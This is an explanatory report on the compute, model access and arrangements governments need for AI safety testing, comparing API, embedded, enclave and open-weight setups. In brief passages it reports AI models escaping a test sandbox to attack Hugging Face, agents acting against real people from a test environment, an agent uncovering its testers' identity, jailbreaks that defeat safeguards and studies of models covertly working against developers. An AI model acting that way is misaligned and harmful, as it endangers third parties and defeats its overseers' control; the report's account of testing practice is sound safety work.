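# National compute capacity and dependence on foreign cloud providers for AI safety testing

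## What does a country need in order to test an advanced AI model?

AI safety testing checks whether an AI model has dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone produce a pathogen, and whether its safeguards against misuse are weak. Developers test their own models, and since 2023 some governments have tested them too, beginning with Britain and the United States. A government needs access to the model and computing power (compute) to run it on, and a small number of companies, most of them American, control most of both. National compute capacity is the compute located within a country. How far the country can rely on it depends a good deal on who operates the data centres. The operator is often a foreign cloud provider, a company that rents out computers over a network.

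### What a model is, and where it runs

Most of the models that governments test are large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A trained model consists of weights, a very long list of numbers that the developer adjusts during training until the model predicts text well. To produce an answer, a computer cuts the input into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It puts the tokens through a long series of multiplications with the weights to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The computer picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. A long answer takes thousands of these rounds, and a test in which the model works on a hard problem for hours takes far more.

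Ordinary processors are too slow for this, so the work runs on accelerators, chips that do huge numbers of multiplications at once (Nvidia's graphics processors, or GPUs, are the best known). The weights also have to fit into the chips' memory. A model with one trillion weights, at one byte per weight, fills 1,000 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100, a widely used accelerator, holds 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone would need at least 13 of them.

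Anyone who has a model's weights and enough accelerators can run it. Most frontier models, meaning those among the most capable at a given time, are closed, which means the developer keeps the weights. Outsiders send text through an application programming interface (API) to machines that the developer or its cloud provider runs, and get text back. The developer can log the requests, limit them or cut the user off. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for download, as the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai have done. Once a tester has a copy on its own disks, the developer has no technical means of taking it back.

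### Evaluation, red-teaming and wider testing

Testing terms are often used loosely. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, applies the term "evaluation methodology" to nearly everything the institute's testers do, from automatic quizzes to trials with human volunteers. Stricter terms are helpful here because different tests use different resources.

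An evaluation, in the narrow sense, measures what a model can do. The institute (AISI) keeps two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry. It first tested people with doctorates or comparable experience, who scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry, and then tested successive models. Models first scored higher than the biologists in 2024 and have since beaten the expert baseline by up to 60%.

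Red-teaming is an attempt to make a model misbehave or to defeat its safeguards. The usual method is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. AISI's specialists write jailbreaks and record how much effort this takes. They found that, for certain kinds of malicious request, one model took 40 times as much expert effort to break as another released six months apart from it. However, they have found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

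Wider safety testing covers what happens once people use the model. In one AISI study, people without a scientific background tried to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, some with a frontier model and some with only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times higher with the model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Because these are odds, the share of people who succeeded rose by less than 4.7 times. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the model group would have, which is still a large effect.

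Running the question set requires the model and a way to mark its answers. Running the volunteer study requires participants, supervision and, however much computing power is available, someone who can judge whether a virus protocol would work.

### The four needs

A test needs access to the model, compute to run the model, a test environment, and staff with permission to handle dangerous material.

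Access to a closed model depends on the developer's consent. AISI has agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for testing before release, but it has no power to impose decisions on companies, as Marta Granados Hernández points out in an opinion piece for CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis. By her account, the institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 before its 2025 release that would have let users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before the public got the model. If the institute had found them a month after release, anyone could already have exploited them. A British minister told the House of Lords in June 2026, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that AISI was one of "only a handful of organisations" with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release.

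Testers also need the right kind of access, which depends on what they are testing. To find out what a model can do, they would prefer a version with the safeguards switched off, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. To find out whether the safeguards work, they need the version that the public will use.

The test environment consists of the isolated computers and simulated networks in which the model acts, and the software that scores it. A quiz requires very little of this, but much more is needed to test an agent, a model that carries out many steps by itself with tools such as a web browser or a command line. AISI tests agents on cyber ranges, which are mock computer networks built for attack practice. Scoring can also be laborious. The institute uses language models to score laboratory protocols from one to ten, where a score below five means that the protocol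 lacks something essential. It then had some of the protocols tried in a real laboratory to check the scores. In AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor says that a tester who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made along the way. The environment therefore has to record every step.

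A country also has to keep the model contained during testing. In 2026, OpenAI models escaped the sandbox (a sealed-off environment) where the company was testing them, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. A country that sets up its own tests of hacking ability takes on the same risk.

AISI has more than 100 technical staff, and its leadership has included a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. This intelligence connection is useful because someone has to know the correct answer to judge whether a model's answer about a pathogen or a power grid is dangerous, and that knowledge may be secret or legally controlled. AISI does not disclose the details of its high-risk tasks, for fear of misuse. Granados Hernández regards access to national security information as the main thing government institutes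 can add to what developers do themselves, and this seems right for biology and cyber attacks.

### Whose machines?

A test uses compute both to run the model and to run the environment the model acts in, and the two are easy to confuse. When an agent is tested on a cyber range, the model runs on accelerators and produces a line of text, such as a command to scan a network. Software passes the command to the range, where ordinary servers carry it out and send back the output as text. The model reads the output and produces the next command. This repeats until the model reaches the goal or uses up its token budget, the amount of text the tester allows it to process in one attempt.

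The servers in the range do little computation compared with the accelerators that run the model, and the two sets of machines can be on different continents. A British institute can run the range in London while the model runs in an American company's data centre. The test stops if either side goes down. Because the institute owns the range, it controls the tasks and the scores, but it can't control whether the model is available.

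There are four ways to arrange a test, and they differ in who owns the machines that run the model.

| Way to test | Owner of the machines that run the model |
|---|---|
| Closed model through an API | The developer or its cloud provider |
| Closed model inside the developer's premises | The developer or its cloud provider |
| Closed model's weights in a facility outside the developer | The owner of that facility, which may be a government, a company or the tester |
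| Open-weight model on the tester's own machines | The tester |

The tester can go ahead without asking the developer only in the last row. Both governments' testers have examined open-weight models. The American centre evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, according to NIST, the US standards agency that houses it, and AISI has compared that model and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 with closed models on cyber tasks. AISI found that the two performed about as well as frontier closed models released four to seven months before them, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. A country that could test only open-weight models would therefore still learn something useful, but in cyber at least it would be several months behind the frontier, and it would miss the newest closed models while their abilities were new.

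The division between open-weight and closed models also limits how a testing institute can use public supercomputers. AISI has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing. It can run open-weight models and do research on these machines, but it cannot run a closed model on them unless the developer provides the weights.

### Who tests for governments

AISI dates from 2023 and describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). That description is out of date, or soon will be, because Andy Burnham's government, which took office in July 2026, decided to break up DSIT and move its work to a new department for business, innovation, science and trade. Computer Weekly reported that a member of the House of Lords asked for reassurance that the institute would keep its momentum through the change. The government still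 listens to the institute. On 30 November its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, warned in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", with no reliable evidence that they will be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham cited the letter before a parliamentary committee the same day, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

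The AI Security Institute's budget is usually given as £66 million a year, including on its own website. In the spending plans of DSIT (2025), that is the allocation for the financial year 2025/26 only, and the institute then receives £60 million a year until 2029/30. The £240 million that a column in Mint mentions alongside the annual budget is the total for those four later years, not extra funding. The Budget of October 2026 promised the institute an additional £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* and Professional Security's *Budget comments*, neither of which gives the period. This would raise the budget to £90 million a year if spread evenly over the same four years, or to £180 million for one year if spent all at once.

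The American counterpart is much smaller and belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It started in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* links that change to a shift towards competitiveness and foreign threats. In late September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* explains that the order did not change the legal definition. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

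The centre's remit, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of risks in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (June 2026) reported new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before release. AP reported that the centre is allocated $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, but the NIST page gives no budget.

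The centre's standing is less secure than its remit suggests. It hired a director in April 2026 and lost him within days, his successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now fills in. Two former officials told AP anonymously that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics expect political pressure on the findings, while others think the connection could bring the centre more money. AP also reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking in August why the centre's reports on how safely certain systems performed no longer appeared. However, NIST has since issued guidance under the new name on handling incidents during training and evaluation.

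Other governments have testing bodies too. The European Union, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia joined Britain and the United States in founding an international network of institutes in 2024, and Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since set up their own institutes. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee that he was opening AISI's capabilities and expertise to other countries, according to the government's account of his appearance (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026).

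A country might still want to run its own tests, because a developer has a commercial interest in a good result and a foreign government can classify its findings or stop publishing them. A national institute can also test for what most concerns the country, such as risks to its power grid or whether the safeguards work in a language the developer never checked.

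## How much computing power does safety testing take?

The computing power a safety test takes depends mostly on how long the tester lets the model work. A quiz question may take a few thousand tokens, while an attack on a cyber range can take a hundred million. The limit the tester sets, called the token budget, affects the model's score as well as the cost of the test.

### Why the score depends on the token budget

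A failed attempt can mean that the task was too hard or that the model ran out of tokens. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a task and three of them succeed, after 1 million, 8 million and 40 million tokens. A tester with a budget of 2 million tokens will record a success rate of 10%. With 10 million it will record 20%, and with 50 million 30%, all for the same model. Testers can show this with a cumulative success curve:

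S(t) = attempts that have succeeded by t tokens ÷ all attempts

If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the score is only a lower bound.

Until late 2025, larger token budgets rarely helped, because models lost track of what they were doing and wasted most of the extra tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that recent models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. AISI and the security company Irregular each tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of their private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used software that condensed the earlier part of an attempt when it became too long for the model to read at once (compaction). Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after using between 10 million and 50 million tokens.

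AISI also found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens might score 30% at 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings at about 5.4 points each, and if the trend continued, the next 25 points would take 1.25 billion tokens. AISI acknowledges that its samples were too small to establish the true success rates. The software around the model may account for some of the gain.

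A larger AISI study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), covers more than hacking. The researchers ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five public benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and added earlier results from two hacking tests, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks. In the new runs, each model attempted every task ten times and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half of the attempts, it learned whether each answer was right. The table shows the gain from the usual budget to the larger one. Where published budgets vary, the usual budget is the top of the range.

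| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Larger budget, tokens | Average gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
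| HealthBench (medical answers) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The gains in mathematics and expert questions are large on average but very uneven, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 tasks. The software gains look small partly because the usual budgets are already big. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the same research, starts the comparison at 1 million tokens and reports an improvement of about 25% on the two software benchmarks. All ten models that McFadyen and colleagues compared on the 71 short hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

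HealthBench scores hardly changed even though the token budget rose more than 600-fold. According to AISI, extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit, which it cannot do with a medical question. A tester could therefore probably run a bank of biology questions on a small token budget, but should not do the same with a cyber range.

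### What a small budget misses

A small computing budget lowers a model's measured performance on long tasks first. AISI measures this with the 80% time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) at which a model succeeds four times out of five. For the best models on hacking tasks, AISI estimates a horizon of about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Over the past year's models, the horizon also grew about 60% faster when AISI measured it at the larger budget. An underfunded tester would therefore underestimate both how capable the models are and how fast they are improving.

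AISI's cyber range The Last Ones would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and every model that completed it used at least 30 million tokens, or at least 1.5 million per hour of human work. AISI's rule of thumb is that an hour-long task takes millions of tokens and a week-long task takes billions. The figure for a week looks high compared with AISI's own data, in which token use rises no faster than human time. If an hour-long task takes 2 million tokens, a 40-hour task should take at most 80 million. However, one model used up to a billion tokens on MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild existing software from scratch, to make progress that would have taken an engineer weeks.

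The most recent example is Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences than AISI's earlier ranges and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Under the 50-million-token limit AISI used in March, at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs would have counted as failures.

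Testers can also miss an ability by running too few attempts. In May 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed another range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. If 30% is its true success rate, a tester with enough computing power for only one attempt would have had a 70% chance of seeing no success, and one with enough for three would still have had a 34% chance. The extra attempts are worth the computing power because a single success is enough to establish a dangerous ability.

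Published scores are a poor substitute for a tester's own runs. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 sources that report results on their benchmarks, and 42 of them gave no token budget. Readers of those 42 can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a small token budget.

### From tokens to chip-hours

A tester that has the weights can estimate the load on its own chips. For each token, every weight in use takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so:

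operations ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

A model's parameters are its weights, and its active parameters are the ones it uses for a given token. Many large models divide their weights into groups called experts and send each token through only a few of them, so a model with a trillion weights might use only 50 billion for each token.

Suppose a testing institute sets 100 tasks and allows ten attempts at each, with 50 million tokens per attempt, for a total of 5 × 10¹⁰ tokens. A model with 50 billion active parameters needs 2 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (5 × 10¹⁰) = 5 × 10²¹ operations to process them. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak but much less in real work, so assume a tenth of that, 10¹⁴. The tests then take 5 × 10⁷ chip-seconds, or about 13,900 chip-hours. A national machine with 5,400 chips, about the size of Britain's Isambard-AI, would finish them in a little over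 two and a half hours.

The tests would take longer than two and a half hours to run, because a model produces its tokens one after another and thousands of extra chips do little to speed up a single attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted 15.4 hours. The two-and-a-half-hour figure measures how much of the machine's capacity the tests use. A tester with 1% of the machine, or 54 chips, would need just under 11 days.

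The inputs are rough. The table shows what happens when any one of them changes tenfold and the others stay the same.

| Assumption | Example | Ten times cheaper | Ten times dearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts (tasks × repeats) | 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Tokens per attempt | 50 million | 5 million | 500 million |
| Active parameters | 50 billion | 5 billion | 500 billion |
| Useful operations per chip per second | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ | 10¹³ |
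| Share of tokens the chips process afresh | All | A tenth | Not possible |
| **Chip-hours** | **13,900** | **1,390** | **139,000** |
| **Time on 5,400 chips** | **2.6 hours** | **15 minutes** | **26 hours** |

Even the higher estimate would occupy the whole machine for only about a day. Errors in the assumptions could add up, though. If the attempts were ten times longer, the model ten times larger and the chips ten times slower, the machine would be busy for 107 days. The lower estimate assumes that the chips run at the H100's peak speed, which is unrealistic.

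Text that the model re-reads could change the estimate of computing power most. At every step, an agent's software sends the model the whole history of the attempt, and McFadyen and colleagues count both input and output towards the budget. If the history grows to 100,000 tokens before compaction cuts it back, and the average step therefore carries 50,000, the agent uses 50 million tokens over 1,000 steps. If each step adds 1,000 tokens of new text, only 1 million of those 50 million are new.

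A machine can cache its intermediate results for the earlier text and process only what is new. By the formula, caching would cut the 13,900 chip-hours here to about 280. The real reduction is smaller because the formula leaves out the work of relating each new token to all the earlier ones. Chips also write text less efficiently than they read it, because they have to fetch the weights from memory again for every token they write. This can bring the useful speed well below 10¹⁴.

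### The memory floor

Slow chips make a test take longer, but without enough memory a tester can't run the model at a practical speed at all. All of the model's weights have to fit into memory, including those not active for the current token, because the next token may use them. At 4 bits (half a byte) per weight, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes up 1.4 terabytes, which requires at least 15 chips with 96 gigabytes of memory each. At 8 bits per weight, it takes up 2.8 terabytes and requires at least 30 of these chips.

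These figures don't include working memory, most of which is used by the cache. If the model stores 100 kilobytes for each token of history, an attempt with 100,000 tokens of history needs 10 gigabytes, and 30 attempts at once need 300 gigabytes, or about three more chips. Storing each weight in fewer bits saves memory, but the rounding can change how the model behaves. A tester who does this to fit a model onto 15 chips should check that it still behaves like the version other people will use.

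If the model has 50 billion active parameters, the 1,000 attempts in the example would take 15 chips 39 days. This is slow but feasible for a small institute. An institute with only eight of these chips couldn't load the model at all.

### Tests that train the model or look inside it

Some tests change the model before measuring it. If a model refuses a task or performs below its ability, fine-tuning (a little extra training on suitable examples) can bring the ability out. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards, so testers want to know how easily someone could do this to an open-weight model.

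Fine-tuning the 50-billion-parameter example on 100 million tokens takes 0.6% as much computation as the tests. Training takes about 6 operations per active parameter per token, three times as many as running the model, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust each weight. For this example, that comes to 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 83 chip-hours at the same speed.

Memory is again the harder limit. A common method of training every weight needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, to hold the weight itself, its latest adjustment and a record of earlier ones. For 2.8 trillion parameters, that is 45 terabytes, which would fill 467 chips with 96 gigabytes each. Testers can avoid most of this with low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, keeping memory use much closer to the minimum for running the model. Either way, they then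 have to test the altered model. Repeating the full set of tests takes another 13,900 chip-hours, so most of the compute in a fine-tuning test goes on the testing.

Inspection tests examine the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates while producing an answer. A tester might train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations, to detect whether the model is treating a situation as a test. The probe takes almost no computing power, but the activations can take a lot of storage. A model with 60 layers and 8,000 numbers per layer, at two bytes each, produces about a megabyte of activations per token, or about a terabyte per million tokens.

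More ambitious methods take more computing power. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network trained to break activations into parts that people may be able to interpret. One with a million parts for a layer of 8,000 numbers has 16 billion weights. By the same formula, training it on a billion tokens takes about 270 chip-hours. Training one for each of the 60 layers takes about 16,000, slightly more than all the tests in the example. Fine-tuning and inspection also require more access than an ordinary API gives.

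Tests of whether a model can do AI research take a lot of computing power for a different reason: the agent trains its own models inside the test environment. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives figures for two of these tests. A single pass of MLE-Bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions, takes 1,800 hours on Nvidia's A10, a smaller accelerator than the H100. RE-Bench, which has seven research engineering tasks, takes 56 to 336 H100-hours. Unlike a cyber range, these test environments need their own accelerators, even if the developer runs the model being tested.

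All of these tests take far less compute than training a frontier model. Training a model with 50 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations, 1,800 times as many as the 1,000 attempts in the example. A country with far too little compute to train such a model can still have plenty to test one.

### What a full campaign costs

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an academic project that compares AI agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs with nine models and nine benchmarks, according to Hugging Face. That is less than $2 a run, but most of these tasks are much shorter than a cyber range. The project ran each combination once, and running each one eight times would cost about $320,000. The software around the model also affects both cost and accuracy. On GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, one agent cost $2,828 and got 28.5% right, while another cost $1,686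 and got 57.6%.

According to the article, academics, journalists and AI safety institutes now run out of money before they reach technical limits. This is plausible for a university group but less convincing for the British institute, where $320,000 is under half a percent of the annual budget, or even for the American centre, where it would be about 3% of the reported $10 million.

McFadyen and colleagues don't report the total computing power they used, but their design lets us estimate an upper limit. Six models made ten attempts at each of 398 tasks, or 23,880 attempts in total. If every attempt had reached its token limit, the models would have used 329 billion tokens. Assuming 50 billion active parameters per model, that would take about 91,000 chip-hours, or 17 hours on the 5,400-chip machine. The true figure must be much lower, because most attempts stopped early, when the model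 found the answer or began to repeat itself.

The example's 13,900 chip-hours would cost about $35,000 at the $2.50 per H100-hour that Hugging Face assumes. Testing through an API could cost less or more. AISI's attempts with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so a thousand would cost about $10,000. Help Net Security reports that the median run on Zero Energy cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At those prices, a thousand runs would cost $168,000 and $429,000 respectively.

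According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra made 12 attempts at AISI's test, and the fastest cost about $50. At the median price per attempt, all 12 would have cost roughly $2,000. AISI had spent five months building the network the model broke into.

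## Which tests run on the developer's machines, and which on the tester's own?

When a government institute tests a closed model, the model almost always runs on machines that belong to the developer or its cloud provider. An institute can run an open-weight model on its own machines, although testers sometimes still use someone else's.

### Testing through an API

Suppose an institute in London is testing a closed model on a cyber range. At each step, the institute's test software creates a request containing the history of the attempt, the model's name and a secret key that identifies the institute's account. It then encrypts the request and sends it to the developer's address.

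A server there decrypts the request, checks the key and the account's limits, and looks up which weights the model name currently refers to. On many services, a classifier, a smaller model that looks for forbidden content, then reads the text and can block it. If the request gets through, the accelerators that hold the weights produce a reply, which another classifier may check. The service counts the tokens and usually keeps a log. It sends the reply to London, where the test software moves to the next step.

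The institute never handles the weights, so it has to trust the developer about which model is answering. It can send the same questions every day and compare the answers, which would probably expose a large change but could easily miss a small one.

Developers also keep changing a model and its safeguards until launch. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, meaning one that works on a whole class of forbidden requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own external red-teaming had confirmed the fix. However, AISI couldn't properly test the final configuration, so its finding applies to the earlier safeguards, and the public has only OpenAI's word that the new ones work.

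For capability tests, the institute wants the safeguards off, which also depends on the developer because the classifiers run on the developer's side. OpenAI has agreed to this several times. TMCnet reported in *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI* that OpenAI gave AISI non-public variants of its models with some protections lifted, and access to the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). In a later cyber evaluation, AISI ran GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers off.

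That evaluation also gave the agents live internet access to download tools, and some of them used it to act against real people and organisations. OpenAI counts 19 such events, of which two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and 17 involved models from another lab. The models ran on the developers' side, but the agents acted from AISI's test environment, so AISI was responsible for containing them.

Rate limits determine how much testing fits into the time available. The example in the previous section, with 1,000 attempts of up to 50 million tokens each, could use up to 50 billion tokens. To process that many in a week, the institute would need a limit of about 5 million tokens a minute. If the developer allowed 1 million a minute, the tests would take almost five weeks. AISI has published a tool called optstop that ends an evaluation once its estimates are precise or stable enough, so the institute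 could run more tests within a limited allowance.

Testers usually get less than five weeks. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen collected the dates that developers and testers have published. AISI received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, and Anthropic launched the model seven days later. The biosecurity group SecureBio had GPT-5.5 for eight days, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for two weeks. With so little time, a low rate limit can leave testers with fewer attempts and make them more likely to miss a rare success.

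The developer can also see the test questions. Encryption protects them in transit, but an ordinary API server has to decrypt them before the model can process them. A contract may forbid the developer from keeping the questions or training on them, but the institute can't check from outside whether the developer complies. If questions from a private biology set ended up in training data, later models would score higher without being any better at biology. The institute may not be allowed to send questions based on secret information at all.

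An agent can reveal more to the developer than the test questions. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research, despite AISI's precautions against this. In an API test, anything an agent discovers and writes down passes through the developer's machines.

### Testing inside the developer

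Some tests need more than the text an API normally returns. A model that deceives its developer might give acceptable answers, so testers want to see how it arrived at them and what its training rewarded. Apollo Research, which specialises in deceptive behaviour by AI models, argues for this access in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026). It regards "black-box" tests, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, as valuable for a first assessment.

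Testers can get deeper access by working inside the developer's offices. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements of this kind with the research groups Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce has published the terms of its own agreement. In the table below, a checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training, and reinforcement learning is training in which the model tries things and receives rewards for good results.

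| Assessor | What it examines | What OpenAI lets it see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether the safeguards would detect it | Selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, evaluation results, records of flagged behaviour |
| Goodfire | Unwanted behaviour that emerges in training | The internals of models, which it analyses with its own software |
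| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run that the company may have missed | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, including at least one for internal use only, their raw chains of thought, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |

METR is also due to assess OpenAI's monitoring systems, but the two had not agreed on the scope when the company made its announcement.

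Most or all of this work runs on OpenAI's machines. The company gives Apollo and Transluce the compute for their tests. It also supplies on-site devices, infrastructure and workspace, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, although Transluce accepts no payment. OpenAI's protocol for the assessments includes a secure on-site environment, so METR and Goodfire almost certainly use its machines too. In an earlier pilot in July and August, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to OpenAI, and both used company devices that never left the premises, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

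OpenAI also decides much of how the assessors work. It approves the staff Transluce sends and rules on requests for more access. UA.News reports in *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* that Apollo's six researchers will spend four months at the company but can speak only with employees OpenAI has authorised. OpenAI can withhold information from them because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because the information is unfavourable.

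Publication is also restricted. Transluce controls its own report, but OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models, so the public will learn nothing directly about the models that outsiders can't examine any other way. The unredacted report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can still say publicly if the restrictions affected its conclusions. In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

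Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to that. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argues in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that a truly independent investigation would not let the company decide so much of what the assessors investigate. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

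These objections are strongest when the aim is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, because employees and their messages are the best evidence of that. They matter less for testing a model, because testers with checkpoints, training records and raw chains of thought have far more to work with than an ordinary API offers, even if OpenAI chooses which ones they see.

None of the four assessors is a government body. A government institute that accepted similar terms would learn more about the model but would depend on the developer for nearly everything else, including office space. Its tests would be no more private than tests run over an API. Transluce, for example, can run some of its own evaluations on OpenAI's models, but it runs them on OpenAI's infrastructure. That may be acceptable for testing whether a model manipulates people, but an institute could hardly use secret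 questions about pathogens on the same terms.

### Closed weights outside the developer

A developer could instead place a copy of its weights in a facility that the tester or a trusted third party controls. Developers already do something similar when they run closed models in cloud providers' data centres. A facility for government testing would have to protect the weights from theft and keep the tests hidden from the developer.

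One option is an isolated deployment, in which the developer installs the weights and the software that runs them on machines with no outside connection, and the testers send their requests over a local network. The developer receives no questions, answers or logs, and can't remotely change the model or cut the testers off. However, the developer has to trust the facility's staff, because an administrator with full control of the machines could copy the weights. The developer also has to deliver each new version to the facility, which is awkward in the last weeks before a launch.

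A hardware-protected enclave requires less trust. An enclave is an area of a computer that even the machine's administrator can't read, and some recent accelerators can be part of one. The developer delivers encrypted weights. When the machine starts, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software in the enclave and signs it with a key that the chip's manufacturer built in. The developer checks the signature and the fingerprint, a step called remote attestation. If the software is the version both sides approved, the developer releases the key that decrypts the weights inside the enclave. The tester can also encrypt the questions it sends into the enclave. The model answers them without the tester seeing the weights or the developer seeing the questions.

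This arrangement still leaves the developer with considerable power. Unless the tester has its own copy of the key, the developer can refuse to release the key the next time the machine starts. The approved software also determines which tests are possible. If it only answers requests, the tester can't fine-tune the model or read its activations. The developer takes a risk too, because a government that owns the building can attack the hardware physically, and enclaves are weaker against physical attacks than against software attacks.

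No government testing institute has publicly reported receiving a frontier developer's closed weights in either of these ways, though governments could keep such an arrangement secret. In the nearest case, OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, but this was for the national laboratories' research and not for the American testing centre. AISI's published work suggests that it relies on open-weight models when it needs weights, including for some of its Model Transparency team's research.

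### Open weights on the tester's machines

To host an open-weight model, an institute downloads the model's files, checks that they are complete and unaltered, and loads them onto accelerators with enough combined memory. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, recommends 64 or more accelerators for its Kimi K3, according to the cloud company Hyperstack. Once the model is loaded, the test software sends its requests to a local address, and the test otherwise runs as it does over an API.

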